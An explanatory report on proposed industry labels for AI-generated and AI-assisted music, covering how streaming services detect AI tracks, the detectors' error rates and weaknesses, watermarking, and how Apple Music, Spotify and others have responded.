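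Apple could make a reasonable estimate of how often suppliers declare wholly AI-made tracks, because it receives their tags and has its own technology for recognising such tracks. It could report what share of the tracks it recognises arrived with a tag. The estimate would leave out tracks the technology fails to recognise, but it would still be far better than having none.

### The case for starting with a voluntary scheme

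The best defence of the coalition is that rules against false declarations need agreed definitions of the labels, because no one could fairly fine a supplier without them. At present, an artist who used AI mastering can correctly tick "AI-Assisted" at Offstep, but the same label would be wrong on a streaming service. Venable warns more generally that unless terms such as "AI-assisted" keep their meaning as they pass between companies, a disclosure could mean different things on different platforms.

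Once the definitions exist, distributors can put them into their contracts. Distributors are well placed to enforce them because they have direct agreements with uploaders and handle the money. They could require truthful answers about AI, withhold royalties for false ones and close the accounts of people who keep lying, all without a new law or the coalition's permission. A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory quickly. Apple's tags were optional in March 2026, but Alston reported that by 20 August the company had told suppliers they were compulsory.

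The vague parts of the definitions matter mainly in borderline cases. A contract could hardly punish a singer for misjudging whether her AI-generated strings are key. But much of the music delivered to the services is wholly AI-made, and someone who generated a song in Suno from a one-sentence prompt and declared it a human recording could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the definitions.

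Distributors, however, may be reluctant to question uploaders about AI use. Many make their money from uploaders' fees or a share of royalties, and one that asked hard questions could lose customers to one that didn't. DIMA (2026), the streaming services' trade body, says its members rely on industry partners to pass along accurate information, so the job falls to companies with mixed motives for doing it. The services could change those motives by refusing deliveries from distributors whose declarations are repeatedly false.

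A simpler improvement would be to stop letting suppliers leave the AI declaration blank. GEMA, the German songwriters' society, requires members who register a work online to tick a box confirming that AI did not create it alone. The aim is to avoid paying for content that involved no creative work, according to GEMA's *Why do I have to confirm during the work declaration process*. Suppliers could still lie, but they would have to make a false statement to get paid, and a distributor could act on that much more easily than on an unanswered question.

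## Can AI music be detected without a declaration

A distributor can act on a false declaration only if it has other evidence that AI made the track. Deezer's detector looks for that evidence in the audio. Most music generators leave traces in the sound, so the detector works even if the uploader lied or the declaration got lost on the way.

### The traces in the sound

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) explains that most generators have two main parts. One produces a compressed description of the music, and the other, a decoder, expands it into a sound wave. All three researchers work for Deezer.

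Decoders usually expand the data in layers called transposed convolutions, which turn each value into several. Suppose the last layer turns each value into eight samples of audio, at 48,000 samples a second. It repeats the same operation every eight samples, so a faint pattern recurs 6,000 times a second. This adds a little energy at 6,000 Hz and its multiples. People don't hear it under the music, but it appears as narrow spikes on a graph of the track's average energy at each frequency.

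The position of the spikes depends only on the decoder's design, according to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which summarises earlier work at Deezer. When researchers trained the same design on different music, the spikes stayed at the same frequencies. A detector that looks for them therefore doesn't need to judge whether a song sounds artificial. Deezer's research inspired a browser extension, described in the University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?*, that also searches for inaudible traces of Suno and Udio.

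### How a classifier learns them

The obvious way to build a detector is to train a program to tell AI songs from human songs. But if the human songs used for training were mostly classical and the AI songs mostly rap, the program might learn to recognise classical music instead.

Afchar and colleagues avoided this by copying 25,000 human-made tracks, running each through nine versions of the compression and decoding stages that generators use. The copies had the same tunes, singers and file quality as the originals, so classifiers could only learn to tell them apart by the decoder's traces. The best classifier was right 99.8% of the time, using snippets of less than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator that makes music from text prompts, although it was not trained on MusicGen's songs.

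A later Deezer method is simpler. It averages the sound over the whole track, subtracts the smooth background and compares the remaining spikes between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz with a learned pattern. It also scored above 99%. Both results come from laboratory tests on unaltered audio from kinds of decoder the detectors had learned.

### Altered tracks and new generators

Afchar and colleagues then altered the tracks in ways any user could and retested the classifier without retraining it. Encodec and DAC in the table are two widely used decoders, here at their highest quality settings.

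| Change to the audio | Encodec tracks detected | DAC tracks detected | Human tracks correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Equaliser | 95.1% | 91.8% | 99.7% |
| Stretched or shortened by up to 20% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 99.4% |
| Added white noise | 23.0% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Re-encoded as a 64 kb/s MP3 | 7.0% | 48.6% | 99.3% |
| Re-encoded as a 64 kb/s AAC file | 0.8% | 3.3% | 99.7% |
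| Pitch moved by up to two semitones | 1.2% | 1.7% | 99.4% |

Almost all the errors are AI tracks classified as human. The classifier seems to label a track as human unless it recognises a trace of AI generation, so damaging the trace hides AI music without making human musicians much more likely to be wrongly flagged. Most people wouldn't compress a release as heavily as 64 kb/s, and ordinary exporting probably does less damage. But a small pitch shift takes seconds in free software, and a fraudster could easily apply one to a thousand tracks at once.

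Changing a track's speed can also prevent detection. Dugelay and colleagues tested detectors on human tracks and songs from Suno v5, some played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their normal speed. They scored the detectors using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most AI tracks and seldom flags human ones. The score for Deezer's spike-matching method fell from 0.998 on normal tracks to 0.008 on altered ones, because changing the speed moves every spike to a new frequency.

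The remedy uses a logarithmic frequency scale. Playing a track 10% faster multiplies all its frequencies by 1.1, which moves the whole pattern sideways on that scale without changing its shape. The new detector slides its learned pattern along the scale until it finds the best match. It scored 0.986 on altered tracks when its training had included some, and 0.732 when it hadn't. Pitch shifting still reduced its F1 to 0.279 on Suno v5, although the researchers think adjusting the threshold for flagging a track could recover much of the loss.

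Detectors can also do poorly on new generators. Classifiers that Afchar and colleagues trained on one family of decoders detected almost nothing from the others. Dugelay and colleagues found that SpecTTTra, another group's detector, scored 0.965 on Suno v3.5 but only 0.360 on v5, which it hadn't been trained on. Detectors therefore need regular updates. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in a story carried by MarketBeat that "you have to update your tool every day" and that the company keeps generating songs to train its detector. Deezer also says it has made progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples of.

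Deezer's figures for AI uploads include only the AI tracks it detects. Some of the roughly 95,000 other tracks it received each day in April 2026 may also be AI-made.

### How many human tracks would be flagged

Deezer received 75,000 AI tracks a day in April, or 44% of deliveries, which implies a total of about 170,000 tracks a day. If we assume for simplicity that the other 95,000 were human-made, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would label about 950 human-made tracks as AI every day. With an error rate of 0.01%, it would mislabel about 10.

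Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page that sells the technology to other companies, puts the false-positive rate below 0.01% but doesn't describe the test behind it. The 99.8% accuracy that Deezer advertises to the public means, according to Deezer (2026), that the detector misses 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks, or about 150 a day at April's volume. A detector could miss that few and still wrongly flag many human tracks, so this figure doesn't help establish the false-positive rate.

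The best published test comes from Deezer researchers Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*. They rebuilt the spike-matching detector and tested it on about 7,500 human tracks and decoded copies of them. It found 99.79% of the copies and flagged none of the originals. When a detector makes no errors on *n* tracks, its true error rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.04%, or 38 human tracks wrongly flagged a day. Supporting a claim of 0.01% would take about 30,000 human tracks with no errors, and Deezer has more than enough music to run that test.

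Deezer's playlist data provide a rough check on the false-positive rate of the system it actually uses. Nearly 57% of the people who switched to Deezer had at least one flagged track in their playlists, so about 43% had none. If each person had 300 tracks, a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged at least one human track for about 95% of them, even if none had any AI music. The real rate must be much lower, only about 0.3% even if every flag were wrong. This is reassuring, though songs that people put in playlists may be easier to classify than a beginner's first upload.

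The harm also depends on where a service uses the detector. Among new uploads, a 1% false-positive rate would make about one flag in 80 wrong, because so many of the tracks are AI-made. In a collection of 1,000 tracks where five are AI-made, the same detector would flag about ten human tracks, so two out of three flags would be wrong. A company that scans its old catalogue therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate than one that scans only new uploads.

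### Tracks that are partly AI

Most detectors are trained on tracks that are wholly human or wholly AI, and they handle mixtures badly. Rigaud and colleagues took 150 songs with separate vocals and accompaniment, passed one or both through a decoder, and mixed them again. The standard detector flagged 55% of the songs when only the vocals were synthetic and 99% when only the accompaniment was.

Drums probably explain much of the difference. The detector examines high frequencies, where percussion is strong, and a singer is silent for parts of a song. Detection also depends on volume. The detector flagged 12% of the songs when the AI vocals were turned down by 12 decibels and 89% when they were turned up by the same amount.

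A recording of a human band with an AI singer should get the coalition's AI-Generated label, but this detector would miss almost half of such recordings. It would flag recordings of a human singing over an AI band, which would probably get the same label, but it couldn't show that the singer was human.

Separating the voice from the band and testing each works poorly, because the separation software spreads the traces of AI generation across both. When Rigaud and colleagues tried it, the detector wrongly labelled 94.7% of the real singers with AI-generated backing as synthetic. Their own method estimates how loud each part is from moment to moment and compares that with the strength of the traces. It cut the error to 26.2%, but the true error may be higher because the separation software had been trained on the same collection of songs used in the test.

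Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, tried to measure the AI share instead. They defined it as the energy of the AI parts divided by the energy of all the parts, and made 21,212 mixtures from 240 songs. A detector that was over 99% accurate on unmixed tracks gave a median score of 0.10 when AI supplied 40–50% of the energy, so its score can't be read as the percentage of a track that is AI. A model trained to estimate the share did much better, with an average error of 7.6 percentage points.

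A streaming service still couldn't use this to choose a label. A lead vocal and a drum track can have the same energy, but the coalition treats the lead vocal as decisive. The standard detector was also much less reliable at recognising AI vocals and bass than AI drums and guitars. The improved model couldn't reliably detect our singer's quiet strings either, because it estimated an AI share of about 5–10% even for songs with no AI.

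Both experiments used human-made musical parts passed through a decoder rather than parts generated by Suno or Udio, and neither applied the usual mixing and mastering. Commercial music could therefore be easier or harder to judge. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) also found that results varied widely between instruments.

*MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports better detection results for human music that AI models had later edited. The best detector missed none of these tracks, the next two missed 1.7% and 4.8%, and others did worse. An editing model may well leave traces across the whole recording, which would make these tracks easier to detect than those with one synthetic part among real ones.

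Some uses of AI leave no decoder trace. For instance, an AI-written MIDI bass line played on an ordinary synthesiser never passes through an AI decoder. Software can search a song's lyrics for patterns typical of chatbots, but Rigaud and colleagues describe the performance of these methods as limited.

For now, the AI-Assisted label has to rely on declarations. This matters more because there is demand for such labels. Wendel reports that in Ipsos's 2026 survey for Deezer, 80% of people wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as on fully AI-made tracks.

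### What happens to a flagged track

Deezer, TIDAL and Qobuz use detection, but a mistaken flag harms an artist more on some of them than on others. Deezer tags the track and keeps it out of recommendations, but genuine plays still earn royalties, according to Interspace Music's *IMPALA Series*. Wendel reported in October that Deezer also plans, by the end of 2026, to let users hide flagged tracks and their artists from search results.

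TIDAL is harsher, tagging tracks it identifies as fully AI-made and, since 15 July 2026, paying no royalties on them. Qobuz announced in February that it would tag AI tracks and remove those used to impersonate artists or manipulate streams, according to Music Business Worldwide. That account mentions no way to appeal at either company.

On Deezer, a wrongly flagged song could eventually be deleted as well as dropped from recommendations. Without recommendations, an unknown musician may struggle to get any plays, and a song with none for six months could fall under the deletion policy that PCWPlus reported in July. It is unclear how far the deletions have gone, since Deezer's October announcement still listed removing content among possible future steps.

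Deezer says artists can appeal if it has flagged them wrongly, but one musician's experience suggests that appealing isn't always simple. In *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, a thread on a distributor's forum, the musician asks about tracks that use AI only for technical processing. The distributor replies that services run their own detectors and that the results override the distributor's data. The musician answers that Deezer had said to take labelling questions to the distributor.

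Distributors have begun to offer their own appeals. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music asks for project files as evidence of how the artist made the music, along with a long social media history, live footage and press coverage. An established band could quickly supply all of it, but if this is our singer's first release, she may have only her recording session to send.

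Well-documented cases of streaming services wrongly flagging human artists are hard to find. The musician on the iMusician forum claims to have tests proving that the detectors are flawed, but nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. The shortage of cases could mean that errors are rare, or that most of the artists wrongly flagged are little known. No service appears to publish how many appeals it receives or accepts.

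Some human recordings may be especially likely to be mistaken for AI music. Rigaud and colleagues point out that software for separating the sounds in a recording can use the same kind of layers as AI decoders and may leave similar traces, although these didn't seem to affect their own test. If the program that isolated John Lennon's voice for "Now and Then" works this way, the song might contain such traces even though the coalition's definitions don't require it to be labeled. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) tests whether software can tell AI versions of songs from edited versions of related songs.

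A flag can also spread to other sites. According to *My track is flagged as AI-generated* by artist.tools, the site's "Possibly AI" badge comes from streaming services' metadata, not from analysing the sound. A track flagged for AI mastering gets the same badge as one made entirely by AI. Users can dispute the badge through a support chat.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, warn that false positives can do irreparable harm to artists' income and reputation. They want people involved in decisions, with detection scores as only one piece of evidence. Deezer, however, automatically removes flagged tracks from recommendations. Checking every track flagged in April by hand would have been impractical, taking 1,250 hours a day at one minute per track. But if the false-positive rate really is below 0.01%, only about ten human-made tracks a day would be wrongly flagged, and a small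 team could easily handle the appeals.

### Watermarks

Generator companies could make detection much easier by watermarking their output. As the software creates a track, it adds a pattern to the audio that is too faint to hear but can be found later by a program designed to detect it. Suno has promised to use watermarks, and some laws call for machine-readable marks.

A watermark can make false accusations extremely rare. If it carries a code of 32 ones and zeros, and an unmarked recording's chance of matching each digit is that of a coin toss, the chance of matching the whole code is about one in 4.3 billion. A service that checked 95,000 human tracks a day would expect one false match in roughly 124 years. Real systems usually accept a few wrong digits so that the mark can still be detected after compression. This makes false matches more likely, but designers can compensate with a longer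 code.

Watermarks are much worse at catching people who want to hide their use of AI. They work only if the generator adds them, and someone running an open-source model can often switch them off. Heavy processing may also damage the mark. Afchar and colleagues think watermarking could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated music as human-made, but call the technique "far from flawless". Streaming services would also need a way to read each company's marks.

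Suno has also promised fingerprints, which avoid some of these problems. A fingerprint is a compact summary of a track that the company keeps in a database, so users can't remove it from the audio. A streaming service could compare each upload with Suno's records if Suno gave it access. Pitch shifting can defeat fingerprinting too, and people already use it on social networks to get copyrighted songs past fingerprint checks.

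In partly AI-made music, a watermark in the strings on our singer's track could show that they came from a generator, if it survived the mix. A watermark in HAVEN's "I Run" could have confirmed that Suno had processed the lead vocal, but not how much of Harrison Walker's singing was left.

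## How artists, critics and companies received the proposal

Suno responded to the labels on 10 July with a statement promising watermarks and fingerprints. Streaming services, record industry bodies and the music press also responded within days. Almost all of them favoured telling listeners when music involves AI, but the companies that would have to show the labels didn't promise to.

### The demand for a visible label

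Music journalists had been asking for AI labels for months. In November 2025, the news and opinion site Saving Country Music (2026) argued that uploaders should have to disclose AI use, as they do explicit lyrics, and that listeners should see the disclosure.

In early June 2026, five weeks before the announcement, Music Business Worldwide founder Tim Ingham argued for labelling AI music in *Label The Slop*. He had heard a song in a clothes shop and looked up the artist, Sunlashed. Deezer tagged the act as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no label. Record companies also wanted streaming services to label AI music. Dennis Kooker of Sony Music had made this his main demand in March, saying that "transparency shouldn't be optional".

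Ingham had two complaints about the AI tags that Spotify and Apple already offered. Listeners had to open a song's credits to find them, although both services put the explicit-lyrics marker on the track itself. The tags also appeared only if the supplier chose to declare the use of AI. Ingham compared this to an honesty box, where customers are trusted to pay unsupervised, and predicted that the people with most to hide wouldn't use it.

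The coalition's icons would deal with the first complaint but not the second, since they would still depend on declarations. Ingham wanted services to check for themselves, as YouTube had begun to do in May for videos containing a lot of AI. He also cited TuneCore's owner, Believe, which had started blocking tracks from unlicensed generators using software its founder calls "99% reliable". These examples support checking for wholly AI-made tracks, but they don't help much with our singer's strings, which current detectors would probably miss.

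According to Ingham, services and distributors were each telling the other to apply the labels, and distributors feared that AI uploaders would move to a competitor. He cites a SIQA study that traced 75.8% of the 1,551 most popular AI tracks to one distributor, DistroKid. The study doesn't cover the many unpopular uploads, but if its figure is right, a strict policy at DistroKid alone would reach most of the AI music that people are likely to hear.

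Ingham also suspected that services were holding back because labels make people listen less, and that record companies wanted labels for the same reason. The experiments he relies on found that people respond less favourably to music labelled as AI, though the effect was mostly small. Services would also lose little listening at present. If AI tracks account for 0.5% of plays, Apple's upper figure, and labels cut those plays by a fifth, total listening would fall by 0.1%, even if people played nothing else instead. His explanation is more plausible for AI-Assisted music, which could include songs by popular artists.

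### Who welcomed the labels

National record industry bodies quickly supported the proposal. ARIA (2026) welcomed it on the day of the announcement, and its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, called it "a practical, proactive step". FIMI, the Italian industry body, posted IFPI's announcement on its website. This support may help the labels spread, but it is weak evidence of their merits, since these bodies represent the same industry as IFPI.

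Herd used most of her last paragraph to defend copyright. She said that labels are a way to inform fans about AI, while copyright gives creators control over the use of their work and payment for it, including when AI companies train on it. Presumably she didn't want anyone to treat labelling as a substitute for copyright.

In a Vice article, *A New AI-Music Tagging System Has Been Introduced*, Galiher (2026) wrote that the system sounded "really promising" and, given how much AI music Deezer receives, "very needed". But Galiher mistook "GenAI", the coalition's abbreviation for generative AI, for the system's name, and wrote that the system would use metadata to determine whether a track involved AI. Readers could easily conclude that software would check each track, when the metadata would only contain what the supplier had declared.

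Saving Country Music called the labels "a very important start" but expected AI creators to try to get around them. It also argued that the labels would protect human musicians from false accusations of using AI. The singer Jesse Lovelock, who deliberately keeps a small online presence, has faced such an accusation. A reader reported that people on Reddit had decided his album was AI-made, and the site's writer replied that he had spoken to Lovelock, who is "definitely real".

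The labels wouldn't help Lovelock much. Undeclared AI music would have no label either, so anyone who already suspected him would have no reason to change their mind.

Another reader pointed out that the proposal didn't seem to cover AI-written lyrics or melodies. Someone replied that the AI-Assisted label was "exactly for that", which is wrong, since the labels cover only the recording. IFPI and the RIAA call the labels "immediately understandable", but people who had read about the proposal were already misunderstanding it, and most listeners would see only the icon.

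### Support without a commitment

DIMA, the streaming trade body whose members include Amazon, Apple Music, Spotify, TIDAL and YouTube, was more guarded. It said it was "following today's announcement closely". Its chief executive, Graham Davies, looked forward to "more detailed and accurate AI metadata" and said DIMA had long asked creators, rights owners and distributors for accurate information about all music. In his statement, he didn't mention the icons or say whether any member would show them.

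Spotify declined to comment and Apple Music did not respond, according to Dawn's *Music industry organisations call for implementing system to label content* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support* (2026) reported that no major service had announced plans to adopt the labels.

Davies's point about metadata was reasonable, but his position also suited the services because it left suppliers to act first. Ingham had described the same stalemate a month earlier.

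A simpler reason for DIMA's lack of commitment may be that its members were already handling AI music in different ways. TIDAL and Qobuz relied on detection, while Spotify relied on declarations. Youbeat's *The Music Industry Just Proposed a Standard for Labeling AI Tracks* (2026) suggests that services might see the coalition's labels as a foundation for their own systems or as a rival to them.

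Distributors recognized that much of the work would fall to them and their customers. RouteNote told artists that they, their record labels and their distributors could become "increasingly responsible" for accurate disclosures. iMusician, another distributor, noted that services might use the AI labels only to inform listeners, or also to decide what to recommend and how much to pay. Suppliers would want to know which before making any disclosure.

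Deezer, which is not on DIMA's list of members, responded separately. A spokesperson called the move towards a unified approach "encouraging" and said Deezer was "ready to support the development of an industry-wide framework", according to Interspace Music's *DiMA, Suno, and Deezer Respond to AI Music Labeling Proposal*. The statement was warmer than DIMA's but did not commit Deezer to using the two icons.

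To adopt the labels, Deezer would have to widen its own tag, which covers only wholly AI-made tracks. For the AI-Assisted label, it would have to rely mostly on what suppliers declare, which it built its system to avoid.

Suno's response was friendlier than one might expect, given that two of the major record companies are suing it. "We believe transparency is important," it said in a statement that Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’* prints in full. Suno presented its watermarks and fingerprints as tools that "empower artists to disclose" their use of AI, and said it should ultimately be "up to artists and platforms to decide how to treat these complex issues".

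Hypebot paraphrased Suno's statement as a call for artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming platforms to decide together how AI disclosures appear. But Suno named only artists and platforms as those who should have the final say. Elsewhere in the statement, it said it was working with rights holders. It probably left them out of the decision deliberately, since record companies own most commercial recordings and had just proposed the labels.

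The coalition proposed a voluntary scheme, although Interspace Music described Suno as pushing back against a "top-down mandate". Suppliers would decide whether to declare AI use. Mixdown's *Music industry agrees on labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks* (2026) notes that each service and distributor would decide whether to display the labels. Suno and the coalition therefore agreed that disclosure should be voluntary, but differed more over who should set the categories. Suno has an obvious interest in this because nearly every complete song its customers make would get the black tile.

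### What the critics objected to

Rudy Cassago, writing for Youbeat, thought the proposal was clearer than most of what the industry had agreed on about AI. He also found it "somewhat overdue", since electronic music conferences had been debating AI since at least 2023. He mainly objected that it left several questions open, including who is responsible for accurate disclosure and what happens if someone removes or falsifies the metadata. The coalition had deferred these questions to its later work on implementation.

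Cassago also asked about AI music that imitates particular artists without using their recordings. Sony Music said in March that it had asked services to remove more than 135,000 songs in which fraudsters used generative AI to impersonate its artists. A fan who saw an AI-Generated label on one of those songs would learn how it was made, but not that the artist wasn't involved.

*We Need a Taxonomy*, published by the law firm Venable in August 2026, calls a choice between "AI" and "Not AI" "too crude for music because music is layered". It doesn't mention the coalition's proposal, which offers two labels instead of one, but the objection still partly applies because neither label shows what the AI did.

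Venable would start by sorting AI tools by function. Assistive tools support a human process such as editing, generative tools create new musical material, and simulation tools imitate identifiable voices, styles or performers. It adds categories for tools that replace existing services, such as background music libraries, and for tools that detect, track or license music.

Venable's categories could show listeners more about how AI was used. On Randy Travis's comeback single, the coalition's AI-Assisted label would show that AI had some part in the record, whereas "simulation" would suggest that it had imitated a voice. But Venable's categories are worse at showing how much AI contributed, because the generative category covers everything from a drum fill to a complete track. The coalition's two labels are meant to show that difference. A service could use both systems, with an icon beside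 the track and the details in the credits.

The coalition's best answer to the criticism that the labels are too coarse is that they are "designed to evolve". It has promised extra information but hasn't given a timetable or said whether the information would cover lyrics. Steve Canfield of Song Cage has criticised the labels for leaving lyrics out.

Venable also worries that a generic AI label could become "a warning sign or stigma". One reader of Saving Country Music said friends and local bands feared the label would be a "scarlet letter" for independent musicians. The reader suspected that major record companies would use AI and hide it, and feared that they wanted AI labels to get young listeners used to AI music. The labels could both stigmatize independent musicians and get listeners used to AI music if listeners came to accept AI from stars but look down on it from unknown musicians,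 though so far this is only speculation.

The site's writer replied that the majors have good reason to oppose AI because it threatens their business. This reply addresses the suspicion about their motives better than the worry about stigma, since an AI label can harm independent musicians even if nobody intended it to. Mitch Glazier's point that transparency leaves artists free to use AI doesn't resolve the worry about stigma either, because artists might still lose listeners by disclosing that they use it.

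A further comment cast doubt on the explicit-content label, the model for the scheme. The reader said that Apple Music had no explicit marker on versions of The Who's "Who Are You" with repeated swearing, but had one on the band's much milder "Daily Records". If that is right, the explicit label can end up on the wrong song, even though noticing a swear word is easier than deciding whether a saxophone part is "key".

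### Few artists responded directly

Few named musicians appear in the published reactions. Mixdown reported that performers' representatives saw the labels as a starting point, but the one it quoted was Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, one of the proposal's eight backers.

Coverage of the labels also mentioned other musicians, but often in connection with different problems. Smithsonian magazine reported that Owen Lyman-Schmidt of the folk duo Makeshift Hammer discovered someone had put the band's recordings on Spotify under another name, slightly sped up or slowed down. The copies had thousands more streams than the originals, which he blamed on bots. The coalition's labels wouldn't have applied, because changing the speed of a human recording doesn't involve generative AI.

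Artists' groups were paying more attention to consent and money. In a June letter, 31 of them, including the Featured Artists Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, complained that record companies and publishers were making AI deals without meaningfully consulting the people whose work was involved. They also said that artists with existing contracts were being included by default, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. An IFPI spokesperson replied that music companies were "leading the fight" to protect artists' and songwriters' rights. The letter came before the labels, so it isn't a response to them, but it suggests why labelling might not have been these groups' first concern.

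In its statement on generative AI and streaming, the American group United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) calls on the industry to protect human work and pay for it properly. The group also campaigns for the Living Wage for Musicians Act, a proposed American law under which streaming services would pay musicians directly.

The musician Damon Krukowski supports the same bill. In late July, writing as dadadrummer (2026) in *A Modest Proposal*, he responded to Deezer's report that AI tracks made up more than half of its new music. He didn't mention the labels. He proposed that services divide their money differently, so that each subscriber's payment goes only to the artists that subscriber plays.

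Krukowski's system would remove much of the profit from fraud without anyone having to identify AI music. In the earlier example, a fraudster spent $1,200 a month on a hundred accounts and collected $6,480 from the shared pool. Under Krukowski's system, he could collect no more than the $1,200 he had paid, minus the service's share, so he would lose money unless he used stolen accounts that other people were paying for. Listeners would still not know whether a person had sung the song.

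## What streaming services have adopted

By early December 2026, no streaming service or distributor appears to have started using the coalition's two labels, which are black and white tiles. In mid-October, the Free Press Journal's *YouTube Music Begins Labelling AI-Generated Songs* covered the plans of YouTube, Apple Music, Spotify and TIDAL, and none of the four had adopted the labels. ARIA does use the coalition's definitions to decide which recordings can enter the Australian charts.

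Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music have built their own systems instead of adopting the coalition's labels. Apple and Spotify began before July, so they already had an interest in keeping their own systems. Apple announced its visible label just under six weeks after the coalition's proposal, and may have settled the design earlier. YouTube had three months to consider the coalition's labels before it introduced its own.

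### Apple Music

Apple told suppliers on 4 March about its four Transparency Tags, which cover the recording (the Track tag), the composition, the artwork and the music video. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*, the Track tag applies when AI generates "a material portion of a sound recording", and the Artwork tag applies to a whole album. The Composition tag also covers lyrics. A song whose composition and recording were generated by Suno would presumably need both the Track and Composition tags.

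The tags were optional at first, though Apple warned in the same newsletter that it would later require them for new deliveries. Schmahl reports for Gearnews that Apple also let suppliers decide what counted as AI-generated. Accounts differ on whether listeners could see the tags. Tim Ingham wrote in June that listeners had to open a song's credits to find them. RouteNote told artists in August that the information had stayed inside Apple's delivery system.

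On 20 August Apple emailed its partners again and made the tags compulsory wherever AI had created a material portion of the content. The rule includes tracks "primarily derived from a generative AI service", such as Suno or Udio. Apple also promised listeners would see a "Made With AI" label on tagged content "later this year", as Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reported.

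That label does not seem to have launched. In mid-October, ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) still listed it as upcoming, and there was no sign of it by early December. Apple has less than four weeks left to launch it as promised.

When it launches, Apple's "Made With AI" label will cover more than the coalition's labels. If a band sings and plays a song written by a chatbot, the recording would carry no label under the coalition's system, but the band's supplier would have to tag the composition for Apple. This requirement addresses Steve Canfield's objection that the coalition leaves out songwriting.

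Alston reports that Apple's "Made With AI" label will appear on tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. Unless Apple also shows which of these AI made, a listener could see the label on an album that people wrote, sang and played themselves, and not realise that it refers to the cover.

Apple has no separate label for lesser uses of AI. Our singer has to decide whether the synthetic strings in her chorus are a "material portion" of the recording, and Apple doesn't appear to have said how much is material. If she decides they are, her track gets the same label as a song generated from one typed sentence. The coalition would give her the white tile, from which listeners who know the scheme can tell that the recording is mostly human.

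Apple has not explained how it will enforce the new rule or what will happen to untagged tracks, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. Apple could check tracks with its own detection technology, but it has not committed in any of its announcements to labelling those that the supplier didn't tag.

Apple's requirement may also leave out older tracks. Its March newsletter suggested that only new deliveries are covered, so suppliers may not have to tag earlier ones. Judging by the number of AI tracks Deezer has detected, tens of millions on Apple Music might never get the label, although hardly anyone plays most of them.

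### Spotify's AI Credits

Apple's tags apply to parts of a release, such as its artwork or composition, while Spotify's AI Credits, which began in April, apply to roles on a recording. A supplier can credit AI as the lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer, much as it would a person. The credits are optional, and only some distributors can send them so far.

Spotify tells suppliers that they can send a credit for any role that was "fully AI-generated". This works well for a human band with an AI singer, because AI did all the singing. It works less well for voice conversion. James Dupré sang "Where That Came From" before a model made the vocal sound like Randy Travis, so the vocalist's role probably was not fully AI-generated. The track may therefore need no AI credit on Spotify, although it would probably get the coalition's AI-Assisted label.

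Listeners still have to open a song's details in Spotify's mobile app to see the credits. Spotify also warns them in *AI Credits* that the absence of a credit "doesn't mean AI wasn't used on a song".

Apple told suppliers in March that it would assume an untagged track involved no AI, whereas Spotify treats such a track as unknown. Spotify's approach is more honest as long as so many suppliers can't send credits or don't bother to. But it makes the credits useless for finding human-made music, because a missing credit doesn't show that a track was made without AI.

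Spotify does not require suppliers to add credits to their existing catalogues. Xania Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" came out before the credits existed, so it needs none unless someone delivers it again.

In August Spotify said that suppliers were submitting "tens of thousands of AI credits" a day, which is the closest any service has come to publishing a declaration rate. The figure can't be compared directly with the roughly 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer was receiving daily that summer, because one track can carry several credits. A song from Suno could carry four, for lyrics, vocals, instruments and production. If suppliers sent 20,000 credits a day and used four on each song, they declared 5,000 songs, or about one in eighteen of the AI tracks Deezer was receiving. If they sent 90,000 and used one on each, they could have declared nearly all of them. Some credits will also belong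 to partly human tracks, which Deezer doesn't count. Spotify could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of tracks that carry AI credits.

### Spotify's AI Persona badge

In 2025, many listeners asked whether the band the Velvet Sundown existed. Its music was drawing large numbers of streams, and its creators had distributed AI-generated photographs of imaginary musicians (Fortune, 2026). Neither Apple's tags nor the AI Credits would have answered the listeners' question. On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced a badge for such cases.

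Spotify uses "AI Persona" to mean an artist whose public identity is an AI-generated, photorealistic human. That identity includes the artist's name, profile picture and album covers, but not the sound of the music. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* tells listeners that an artist with the badge may release music that is fully human-made, fully AI-generated or a mixture.

Artists on Spotify can declare that they are AI Personas and get a badge reading "AI Persona". Spotify also reviews profiles itself. If it decides that an artist is an AI Persona, the badge reads "Likely AI Persona", and the artist can appeal or confirm the decision. Spotify started its reviews with artists above an audience size it has not published, and says these artists account for the vast majority of profiles people visit.

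Spotify's badges had reached listeners by 20 October, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks* (2026). They appear on the artist's profile and in search results. Spotify also announced that they would appear beside the artist's name in playlists from mid-September, but its help page for listeners describes this as "coming soon".

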